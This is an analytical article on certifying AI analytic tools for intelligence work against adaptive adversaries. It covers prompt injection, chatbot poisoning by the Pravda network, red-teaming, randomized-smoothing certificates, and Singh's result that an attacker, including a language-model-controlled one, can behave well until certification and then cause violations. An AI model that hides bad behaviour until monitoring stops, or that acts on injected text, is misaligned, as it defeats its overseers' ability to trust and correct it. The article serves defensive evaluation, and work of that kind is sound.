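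Prompt injection does a different kind of harm, because the planted text acts on the model as an instruction. For example, the claims in a captured file could all be true, but the file could also include a paragraph instructing the model to leave one unit out of its summary.

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text, with no internal boundary between them, so the NCSC thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. It describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit the damage, for example by withholding powerful tools from a model that reads outsiders'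 email. The NCSC says a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

This is good advice for an assistant that sends messages or changes files. It protects an analyst less, because an opponent wants to corrupt the summary itself, and a model with no tools or network connection can still leave a brigade out of its summary.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material, mostly from Russian state media and Telegram channels, in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, exposed 193 of the sites in February 2024. Few people seem to read them, so some researchers suspected that they were aimed at search engines and language models.

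In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested the idea on ten leading chatbots. It asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts per claim: an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written as if from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 151 (about 34 percent) repeated the false claim, 217 debunked it and 82 gave no information. In 56 answers the chatbot linked to a Pravda article.

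Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in a study published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. They put 13 questions to four chatbots. About 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often to warn that the claim was disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers about subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the cause was a "data void", a shortage of good sources, rather than successful manipulation of the models.

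The choice of questions accounts for much of this difference. NewsGuard asked about claims it knew the network had promoted, and two of its three phrasings pushed the model toward the falsehood. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, measured the effect of phrasing in October 2025, though it counted citations of Russian state-linked sources rather than false answers. Chatbots cited such sources in just over a tenth of answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of answers to malicious ones.

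A chatbot's measured error rate depends on the subjects of the test questions as well as their phrasing. For example, a chatbot might repeat a falsehood in 40 percent of answers on subjects where planted pages are nearly the only ones available, and in 2 percent of answers on other subjects. Its error rate would be about 32 percent if 80 percent of the test questions concerned the first kind of subject, but about 6 percent if only 10 percent did.

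For an intelligence agency, the higher figure is probably the better guide. Alyukov's explanation is reassuring to members of the public, who mostly ask about things that newspapers cover. But analysts ask about closed cities and secret weapons programs, where there are few reliable sources because the opponent has kept other people out. The opponent can then fill that gap with planted documents. A tool that errs only where good sources are scarce will therefore err on the questions that matter most to analysts.

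### Five reports or one

The Pravda sites also produce copies, so a single claim can appear on dozens of sites. Bayes' rule gives the effect of counting these copies as separate evidence. The odds that a claim is true after seeing some evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose an analyst gives a claim odds of 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5 percent. Five reports then support it, and each is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by three five times, which gives 243 to 20, or about 92 percent. If they are five copies of one report, the analyst should multiply by three only once, which gives 3 to 20, or about 13 percent.

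| Independent origins behind the five reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 92% |

Usually nobody knows for certain whether reports are copies. It might seem that a small suspicion should lower the answer only a little, but it can lower it a lot. Say that an outlet has a 60 percent chance of carrying the claim if it is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false, which is again three to one. Five independent outlets would all carry a true claim only about 8 percent of the time, but five outlets that copy from one would do so 60 percent of the time. Complete agreement is therefore a sign of copying. If the analyst begins with just a 5 percent suspicion that the five copy each other, the probability that the claim is true comes out at about 34 percent instead of 92. At a 50 percent suspicion it is about 14 percent. (The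 analyst must be able to see that none of the five outlets stayed silent.)

Even the 13 percent figure assumes that the original report has some value as evidence. If an opponent would have published it whether or not the claim was true, it has none, and the probability stays just under 5 percent however many sites repeat it.

### Deception aimed at the analyst's conclusion

An opponent may design a set of documents around the conclusion the analyst is likely to draw. Pareschi, a computer scientist at the University of Molise, describes three ways of doing this in cyberattacks, where the defender is trying to identify the attacker. All three apply fairly well to planted documents.

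In mimicry, the attacker imitates another group's habits so that the defender blames that group. In obfuscation, the attacker scatters clues that fit no explanation well, which keeps the defender undecided. In misdirection, the attacker finds a wrong explanation that the defender already leans toward and supplies more evidence for it. Pareschi considers misdirection the most serious because the defender ends up confident and wrong.

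His proposed defense is a rule for when to commit to an explanation. Each candidate explanation gets a score based on how well its parts fit the observations (*b*, from 0 to 1) and how well they fit each other (*c*, from −1 to 1):

score = *b*(1 + *ηc*) / (1 + *η*),

where *η* sets how much the internal fit counts. The system commits to the leading explanation only if its score passes a threshold and it leads every incompatible rival by a set margin. Otherwise the system lists the explanations that remain plausible, together with the evidence that would separate them.

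His example is a six-month intrusion that begins with a compromised software update. With *η* at 0.3, sophisticated cybercrime scores 0.832, patient espionage by a state 0.812, and a state imitating criminals 0.799. All three pass the threshold of 0.75, but the highest score leads the next by only 0.020, less than the required 0.10, so the system does not commit to any of them. It recommends checking whether the intruders ever tried to make money from their access.

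Pareschi has not tested the method on real cases. He computed the scores, but the scenario, the list of possible motives and the judgments about which explanations conflict are illustrative. He says the examples do not validate the settings. A second example, about a disease outbreak, also ends without committing to an explanation. A program that always declined to answer would have done equally well on both, so neither example shows that the rule can recognize a correct explanation.

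The rule's value would also depend on the type of deception. It could help against mimicry if the true culprit scores nearly as high as the one being imitated. Against obfuscation, the system stays undecided, which is what the opponent wants. Successful misdirection satisfies both conditions, as Pareschi acknowledges. Because a language model proposes the explanations, the true one may never be on the list. The output format is probably the most useful part for an intelligence agency, because two plausible explanations and the next thing to check help an analyst more than a single answer with a percentage.

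### What an analyst's tool should have to do

Each of these problems suggests a requirement that an agency can set. First, every claim in a summary should have its own citation, linked to the passage it came from. If the summary only lists 20 sources at the end, readers can't tell that its most important sentence depends on one forged order. Another prototype from the NSA team does something similar. It splits a document into small units of content, determines how each should be classified and cites the guidance it used. Testers should check whether each cited passage supports the claim, with particular attention to dates, quantities and the word "not".

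The tool should also group reports by common origin. Comparing the wording will find straight copies, but a language model can easily reword or translate a report, so the tool also needs records of who first supplied each one. When those records are missing, shared mistakes are a good clue to a common origin. The NSA team's system removed repetitive passages, which is sensible if the aim is a short answer, but an analyst needs to know that they existed. The tool can note this briefly, for example as "five reports, one known origin". If it can't determine whether the reports share an origin, it should mark this as unknown and not count them as five independent reports.

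As the Curveball case showed, summaries need to preserve the ratings of their sources. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that a finished document does not normally include the source biases an analyst weighed. It proposes storing the reasoning as structured data, which would make this easier to fix. But it also proposes merging source handling and judgment into a single operation. That seems risky where deception is likely, because an analyst who comes to distrust a source needs to change that source's rating separately and see which conclusions change.

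The NCSC's position means that an agency can't expect to separate documents from instructions completely, but it can make injection harder. Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) marked or encoded outside text so that the model could recognize it as material to analyze, and the success rate of attacks fell from over 50 percent to under 2 percent in their experiments. An opponent who knows about the marking may succeed more often. A stronger defense is to have the model read each document separately and fill in fixed fields, such as place, date and unit, before the results are combined. An instruction hidden in one document is then much less likely to affect what the model reports about the others.

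Testers have to plant false documents deliberately to learn whether these measures work. The fairest test runs each question twice, once on a clean collection and once with the planted documents added. If a tool gets 10 of 200 questions wrong on the clean collection and 46 wrong on the other, the planted documents account for 36 extra errors, or 18 percent of the questions. Testers should include forgeries, copied reports and hidden instructions, and report the results for each separately. They should also report subjects with many genuine documents separately from those with hardly any, since the Pravda studies suggest that an average over both would depend mostly on how many of each the test included.

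Finally, the tool should be able to decline to answer. Testers have to measure how often it declines both questions with planted evidence and ordinary ones, because a tool that never answers would pass a test made up only of the first kind. A tool that declines 70 of 100 questions with planted evidence and 5 of 100 ordinary ones is more useful than one that declines 90 and 60, respectively. The tool should also give its reasons for declining. An opponent who can't make an agency believe a lie may settle for flooding a subject with planted documents until the tool stops answering questions about it, and an analyst can respond to that only if the tool reports that the sources conflict.

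### Whether human review is enough

The usual answer to these risks is that an analyst will check the work. Ellis promised that the new assistants won't do analysts' thinking for them, but the Cipher Brief's article on speed claims that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. Even careful review has had mixed results in experiments.

One of the clearest studies of how people rely on AI advice comes from medicine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced group fell from 82 to 46 percent. Many radiologists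 followed the wrong suggestions even though they had the image in front of them and the training to read it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an algorithm. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make analysts more trusting of AI.

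*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI (2026)*, an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. The article argues this but reports no experiment on analysts. Intelligence analysts may well do better than radiologists, since checking sources is a large part of their job. They may also do worse, because their mistakes are less likely to come to light than a radiologist's, which usually show in the patient's later health.

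Human review helps under some conditions. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either. Analysts may have that advantage if they know a source's history or have a radar image the model never saw. They lack it if they have only the model's summary and the documents it selected, because the summary will match its citations even if the documents were planted.

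The way an agency organizes the review also matters. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide first and see the advice afterwards. This reduced overreliance more than showing them the AI's explanations did, although participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Analysts under deadline may also dislike these designs. An agency could start by using them for judgments where an error would do the most harm, and slip known forgeries into the analysts' ordinary work to find out how many they catch.

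## Certifying a system against an adversary who adapts

An agency that tests its tools with known forgeries will sooner or later have one that passes every test. Suppose a summarizing tool handles 300 randomly chosen documents without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^300. The usual way to interpret a clean record of *n* trials is to find the failure rate that would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

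upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the tool has no failures in 300 trials, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails on no more than about 1 percent of documents of the kind they tested.

Suppose the tool always fails on one class of document, such as messages in a particular dialect, and this class makes up 0.1 percent of the test inputs. The chance that 300 random tests include no documents from this class is 0.999^300, or about 74 percent. The 1 percent bound would still be correct, because the tool fails on only 1 ordinary input in 1,000. But an opponent who discovers the weakness can send only documents from that class, and then the tool fails every time. Testers would need about 3,000 random documents for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one from that class.

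### Average and worst-case error

Let *f*(*x*) be the tool's answer to an input *x*, and *y* the right answer. *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over the test inputs. *A* is a stated list of things the opponent can do to an input, including nothing at all. Then

average error = E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

worst-case error = E[max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*f*(*a*(*x*)), *y*)].

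Suppose testers photograph 100 launchers three times each: uncovered, under a tarpaulin, and under a net. The detector misses 4 uncovered launchers, 20 under tarpaulins and 30 under nets, and it misses 42 in at least one of the three conditions. Its average error on uncovered launchers is 4 percent. Its worst-case error is 42 percent, which is the share it would miss if the opponent picked the best covering for each launcher. If the opponent had to buy one covering for the whole force, nets would work best, and the detector would miss 30 percent.

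The formula still averages over the inputs, so it understates the tool's error when the opponent chooses those as well, as in the dialect example. The result also depends entirely on the list *A*. Adding another kind of net to the list can raise the worst-case error but cannot lower it, so the result may also be too low if the list omits a kind that nobody thought of.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams to measure average and worst-case performance separately, possibly with different methods. A conventional test plan spreads its tests across the expected conditions and interpolates between them. This works for an aircraft, whose behavior mostly changes smoothly, but a machine-learning model can fail at scattered points between the tested conditions. For the worst case, the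 guidebook recommends sequential red-teaming, in which each attack's result guides the next. If this search finds an error rate of 42 percent, that figure is only a lower bound on the worst case, since a better team might have found a higher one.

### A guaranteed distance

Certified robustness does provide an upper limit, but only for a narrow set of changes to the input. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that people usually cite. It works like this:

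1. Make many copies of a picture and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise has standard deviation *σ*.
2. Have an ordinary classifier label each copy, and report the most common label.
3. From the counts, calculate a cautiously low estimate of how often the top label comes up (*pA*) and a cautiously high one for the runner-up (*pB*).
4. Calculate the certified distance, *R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

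Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If *σ* is 0.5, *pA* is 0.9 and *pB* is 0.1, the converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, and *R* is about 0.64. No change to the picture smaller than *R* can alter the reported label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.64 could shift one pixel by about 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by about 16 levels each.

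The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would be most affected by such a shift, and *R* is the distance at which that classifier would change its answer. They assumed nothing about how the classifier works or how the attacker finds the change. Unlike red-team testing, the guarantee therefore covers every attack within *R*, including attacks not yet invented.

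The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the classifier tuned for a distance of 0.5 was right on 67 percent of ordinary pictures, and both right and certified at that distance on 49 percent. For a distance of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 percent. A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the method estimates its probabilities from a sample. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes a further gap caused by the way computers round numbers. Someone can build a model that passes the standard procedure at chosen points even though a small change to the input would change its answer. The paper also gives a correction that adds very little overhead in image classification.

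Camouflage easily exceeds these distances. In a black-and-white satellite image at 30 centimeters per pixel, a launcher 12 meters long and 3 meters wide covers about 400 pixels. A net that changes each pixel by 60 brightness levels moves the image a distance of about 4.7, more than seven times the *R* in the example.

A decoy raises a different problem, because the distance is measured from whatever picture the agency received. If the picture shows a decoy that the classifier labels a launcher, the certificate guarantees only that small changes to the picture won't change that label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out more generally that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but doesn't show that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the input. An input altered by a successful attack can also have a certificate.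 They also warn that users who trust the word "guarantee" may drop other security measures, and that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search.

There may be no measurable distance between a false report and a genuine one. For example, a forged order to a missile brigade can match a genuine order word for word.

### An attacker who waits for the certificate

An opponent can also behave well until the tests are over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm this allows. In the model, an evaluator watches a system do one task after another and records whether each ends in a violation. When the record is good enough, the evaluator issues a certificate, stops watching and can't take the certificate back. The attacker can tamper with what the system sees, and Singh makes three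 assumptions about this access:

- While the attacker is dormant, nothing the evaluator observes differs from an unattacked system.
- The attacker notices the certificate before the next task.
- The attacker still has access afterward.

Under these assumptions every test leaves room for harm, even one that adapts or uses secret random choices. Let *n* be the number of tasks, *S* the task at which an unattacked system would earn its certificate, and *v* the chance of a violation when the attacker is active. An attacker who waits for the certificate can expect

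*v* × E[max(*n* − *S*, 0)]

violations after it. If *S* is always 10, *n* is 40 and *v* is 0.9, that makes 27. Singh also proves that waiting is the best possible strategy against one standard test, provided that each intervention affects only the current task and the attacker can intervene as often as it likes.

The third result applies when the certificate authorizes *H* further tasks that nobody inspects. Suppose unattacked systems have a violation rate of *p* and earn a certificate with probability at least 1 − *γ*. The attacker can then cause at least *H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *γ*) extra violations on average. With 1,000 tasks, *v* at 0.5, *p* at 0.02 and *γ* at 0.05, this is 456. A stricter or later test lowers this figure only if it also denies certificates to more sound systems.

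An intelligence agency's opponent fits these assumptions fairly well. It can send genuine documents while the agency is testing and plant false ones later. It may also know roughly when to start, since the CIA's timetable for AI assistants is public.

Singh ran experiments with two simulated robots that pack objects together and with a simulated banking assistant. For the robots, a violation meant that their commands would bring them closer together than a set distance. Some attackers, called "rate trackers", didn't wait for the certificate. They looked at the results after every batch of eight tasks and adjusted how often they intervened to keep the number of violations near a target. Other attackers waited for the certificate and checked for it every four or eight tasks.

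| Setting | Attacker | Task at which the system was certified | Violations afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, first world | Rate tracker | 12 | 14 in 28 tasks |
| Robots, first world, longer run | Rate tracker | 21 | 30 in 59 |
| Robots, second world | Rate tracker | 7 | 15 in 32 |
| Banking | Rate tracker | 9 | 11 in 31 |
| Robots, first world | Waits, checks every four tasks | 3 | 34 in 36 |
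| Robots, first world | Waits, checks every eight tasks | 10 | 23 in 30 |
| Robots, second world | Waits, checks every eight tasks | 8 | 14 in 31 |

In other runs, Singh left each of eight kinds of tampering in place throughout. The evaluator certified five of the eight in the first world, where 17 violations followed, and all eight in the second, where 68 followed.

These counts are limited evidence about real certification because the test was designed only to exclude violation rates of 88 percent or more, which Singh calls a diagnostic setting and not a proposed safety threshold. In the first world, three clean tasks in a row were enough to pass. The test did reject the three worst kinds of tampering there, which caused violations in nearly every task. Even without tampering, the robots came too close in 22.5 percent of calibration tasks in the first world and 45 percent in the second.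 A stricter test would need far more data than the experiment's 40 tasks. Ruling out a rate just one percentage point above that 45 percent would take about 23,000 tasks on average.

A separate banking experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Singh continued each of 48 certified histories for four tasks, once with the attacker active and once without. There were 96 violations in 192 tasks with the attacker and none in 191 without.

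Keeping the certificate secret may not help much. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and had only hints, correct 80 percent of the time, about whether testing was still going on. On average, it estimated the probability that testing had ended at 7 percent during the tests and 74 percent afterward. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random, but the difference is no longer clear if the missing results are counted in the least favorable way.

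These results all come from simulations by one author, who has not released the code or detailed records with the preprint. But the theorems don't depend on the simulations. Rejecting the theorems' conclusion requires rejecting one of their assumptions, and the easiest to change is the assumption that the evaluator stops watching.

### What continued monitoring can achieve

Singh's alternative is a monitor that can shut the system down for good. After every task it updates a score that compares the record with a range of violation rates above an accepted rate, *p*0. It stops the system when the score passes 1/*α*, where *α* is the accepted chance of a false alarm. Over *H* tasks (at least eight), the number of violations above the accepted rate can never exceed

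√(½*H*(ln(*H*/*α*) + *ε*)) + 1, where *ε* = (1 − *p*0)/(4*p*0).

This holds even if the attacker can see the score. With *p*0 at 22.5 percent and *α* at 5 percent, the limit is about 22 extra violations in 100 tasks and about 257 in 10,000, so it falls from 22 percent of the tasks to less than 3 percent.

In a live test on the banking assistant, the monitor cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks. It stopped 45 of the 48 attacked systems and none of the 48 unattacked ones. Violations fell partly because the attacked systems completed only about half of their tasks.

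The monitor has to detect each violation when it happens, but an intelligence agency can rarely observe violations as they occur. For an analytic tool, the agency therefore has to create some violations itself by planting forgeries for which it knows the correct answers.

### From test results to an assurance case

An official deciding whether to approve a tool needs to know which claims the test results support. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for the Defense Department built around the assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a claim about a system is true. The top claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers break this claim into smaller ones that someone can check.

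The process has three phases. In the first, developers describe the system, its uses and its foreseeable misuses, define the claims, and settle what evidence each claim needs and who will accept it. In the second, they test, fix problems and test again until the reviewers accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in use, staff monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when a possible new risk appears.

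An assurance case makes it easier to see why a particular result should justify a particular use than an accreditation of test procedures such as AGAIM, or a general duty to carry out TEVV. But Kapusta and colleagues let each program set its own pass marks. They mention an adversary feeding deceptive data to a military decision aid, and call for red-teaming. They do not list an opponent learning how the tool works as a reason to reassess it, although that could count as a new risk. An agency that worries about deception should list that reason explicitly. It should also write down the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, because an opponent will try to break them.

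### A small case for an analytic tool

A hypothetical tool answers analysts' questions about the location of a foreign missile force. It runs on a commercial language model, searches a store of source reports, intercepts and press articles, and cites a passage for every claim.

In the threat model, the opponent is the government whose force the agency is tracking. It wants the agency to miss a brigade's move or to report a brigade where there isn't one. It has tested its methods on the public version of the model, and it changes them when they fail. It can get up to five documents on any subject into the document store, through websites and a source it controls, but it can't alter the model or the documents already there. The limit of five is the weakest assumption, since publishing more web pages costs little.

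Analysts may use the tool to search and draft summaries. They may not base a key judgment on its answer alone, and any claim that a brigade has moved needs support from a sensor or from a source outside the store. The approval covers this version of the model and this missile force, and expires after six months. The Department of Defense policy described in the guidebook likewise ties accreditation to a specific intended use.

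| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| On ordinary documents, no more than 1 cited claim in 100 misstates its source. | Testers found no errors in 300 randomly chosen claims. | Future documents resemble the sample. |
| Planted documents change the answer without a warning on no more than 10 percent of questions. | The red team succeeded on 9 of 200 randomly chosen questions. | The opponent is no more skilled than the team and plants no more than five documents. |
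| The model has no backdoor of the tested kinds. | A scan found none. | The scanner works as well on this model as on the ones used to test it. |
| Staff can switch the tool off within an hour and find every product that relied on it within a week. | Staff managed both in two unannounced drills. | Analysts record each use of the tool. |

The red team succeeded 9 times in 200, a rate of 4.5 percent, with a 95 percent upper confidence bound of just under 8 percent. Because the testers drew the questions at random, the bound applies to other questions of the same kind, but it doesn't apply to other attackers, since nobody can randomly sample tricks that opponents haven't tried yet.

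The value of the second claim therefore depends on the team. Its members should not report to the office that wants the tool, and their pay and promotion should not depend on the result. The team needs people who know how this government deceives, a native speaker of its language, and specialists in attacking models. They should have a copy of the tool and a description of its defenses, because the opponent may eventually obtain both. The agency and the team should agree in advance on what counts as a success, and they need the chief AI officer's approval for the whole campaign.

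The team should work for a fixed period, such as a month, and log every attempt, including failures. The log can show whether the team was still finding new kinds of attack when the period ended. If it found the last one on the third day, the weeks without another are some evidence that the easy ones are exhausted, but if it found one on the last afternoon, the month was too short. After the developers have fixed the weaknesses, the team should attack again with methods it held back from the first report.

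Given Singh's results, some of the team should keep working after approval. Each month they could add 20 new forgeries to the tool's document store, each with a hidden tag that lets staff remove any trace of it before a product leaves the office. If 10 percent of forgeries normally get past both the tool and the analysts, the chance that six or more will do so in a given month is about 1 percent. If the true rate rises to 40 percent, that chance is 87 percent. Six is therefore a reasonable alarm level, although with monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 13 percent. A monitor like Singh's controls the false-alarm risk over the whole period.

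The forgeries test only how the tool handles tricks the agency has thought of, so staff should also recheck its old answers when better evidence arrives, for example when a satellite image establishes where a brigade was in March.

The agency would withdraw the tool if any of these things happened:

- Six or more of a month's 20 forgeries get through.
- The tool passes on a real deception as fact, and an analyst relies on it.
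- The opponent obtains the model, the test documents or a description of the defenses, or a breach makes this likely.
- The vendor or the agency changes the model or the search settings without repeating the tests.
- Nobody runs the monthly check for two months in a row.

The third condition applies even when the tool's scores haven't changed, and the last one prevents an approval from outliving its evidence.

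Withdrawal is practical only if analysts have another method to return to. The guidebook describes "runtime assurance", in which a monitor switches from the machine-learning model to a less capable but more dependable alternative when it detects signs that the model may be unreliable. For this tool, the alternative would be keyword search and reading the reports. The guidebook recommends testing the alternative as well, and checking for fatigue and slow responses if it depends on people. But an automatic monitor that checks for unusual inputs would probably not flag a forged report, because the forger has tried to make it look ordinary.

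A government that can't fool the tool might also exploit the withdrawal rules, setting off the alarms on purpose so that the agency withdraws the tool before a crisis. The agency can limit the damage by withdrawing the tool for one subject at a time where the problem allows it. It should be slower to bring the tool back, since Singh's limit assumes that a stopped system never restarts, and each restart gives the attacker another chance.

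### How far bounded claims can go

The main objection to certification is that no finite test can cover an opponent who adapts. Singh's theorem supports this objection, as does the long record of published defenses that failed against attackers who studied them. On this view, an assurance case could even do harm, because officials could keep quoting its figures after the opponent has made them obsolete.

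Kapusta and colleagues would reply that no system is free of risk, and that the decision is whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the purpose. The same objection applies to analysts working without the tool, who have also been fooled and can't read everything that arrives. The objection rules out a permanent certificate, but it has much less force against an approval that covers one use, expires after six months and lapses when the opponent learns too much.

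Layers of checks help if the agency measures them together. Suppose planted documents fool the tool on 8 percent of the questions they target, and analysts normally catch half of all forgeries. If the two sets of errors were independent, 4 percent would get through. But they are probably related, as with decoys and paired sensors. If analysts catch only a quarter of the forgeries that fooled the tool, 6 percent would get through. The agency can measure the combined rate directly by planting forgeries at the start of the process and counting how many reach a finished draft.

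The reply is weakest when a lot depends on a single judgment. Even with perfect information about every violation, Singh's monitor in the first robot world could allow up to 22 extra violations in 100 tasks. An agency might tolerate similar errors in a tool that sorts press reports, because analysts can correct them later. But a government preparing a surprise attack may need the agency to believe only one false report. A monthly check is unlikely to catch that report in time, so such a high-stakes judgment needs evidence the opponent would have had to fake separately.
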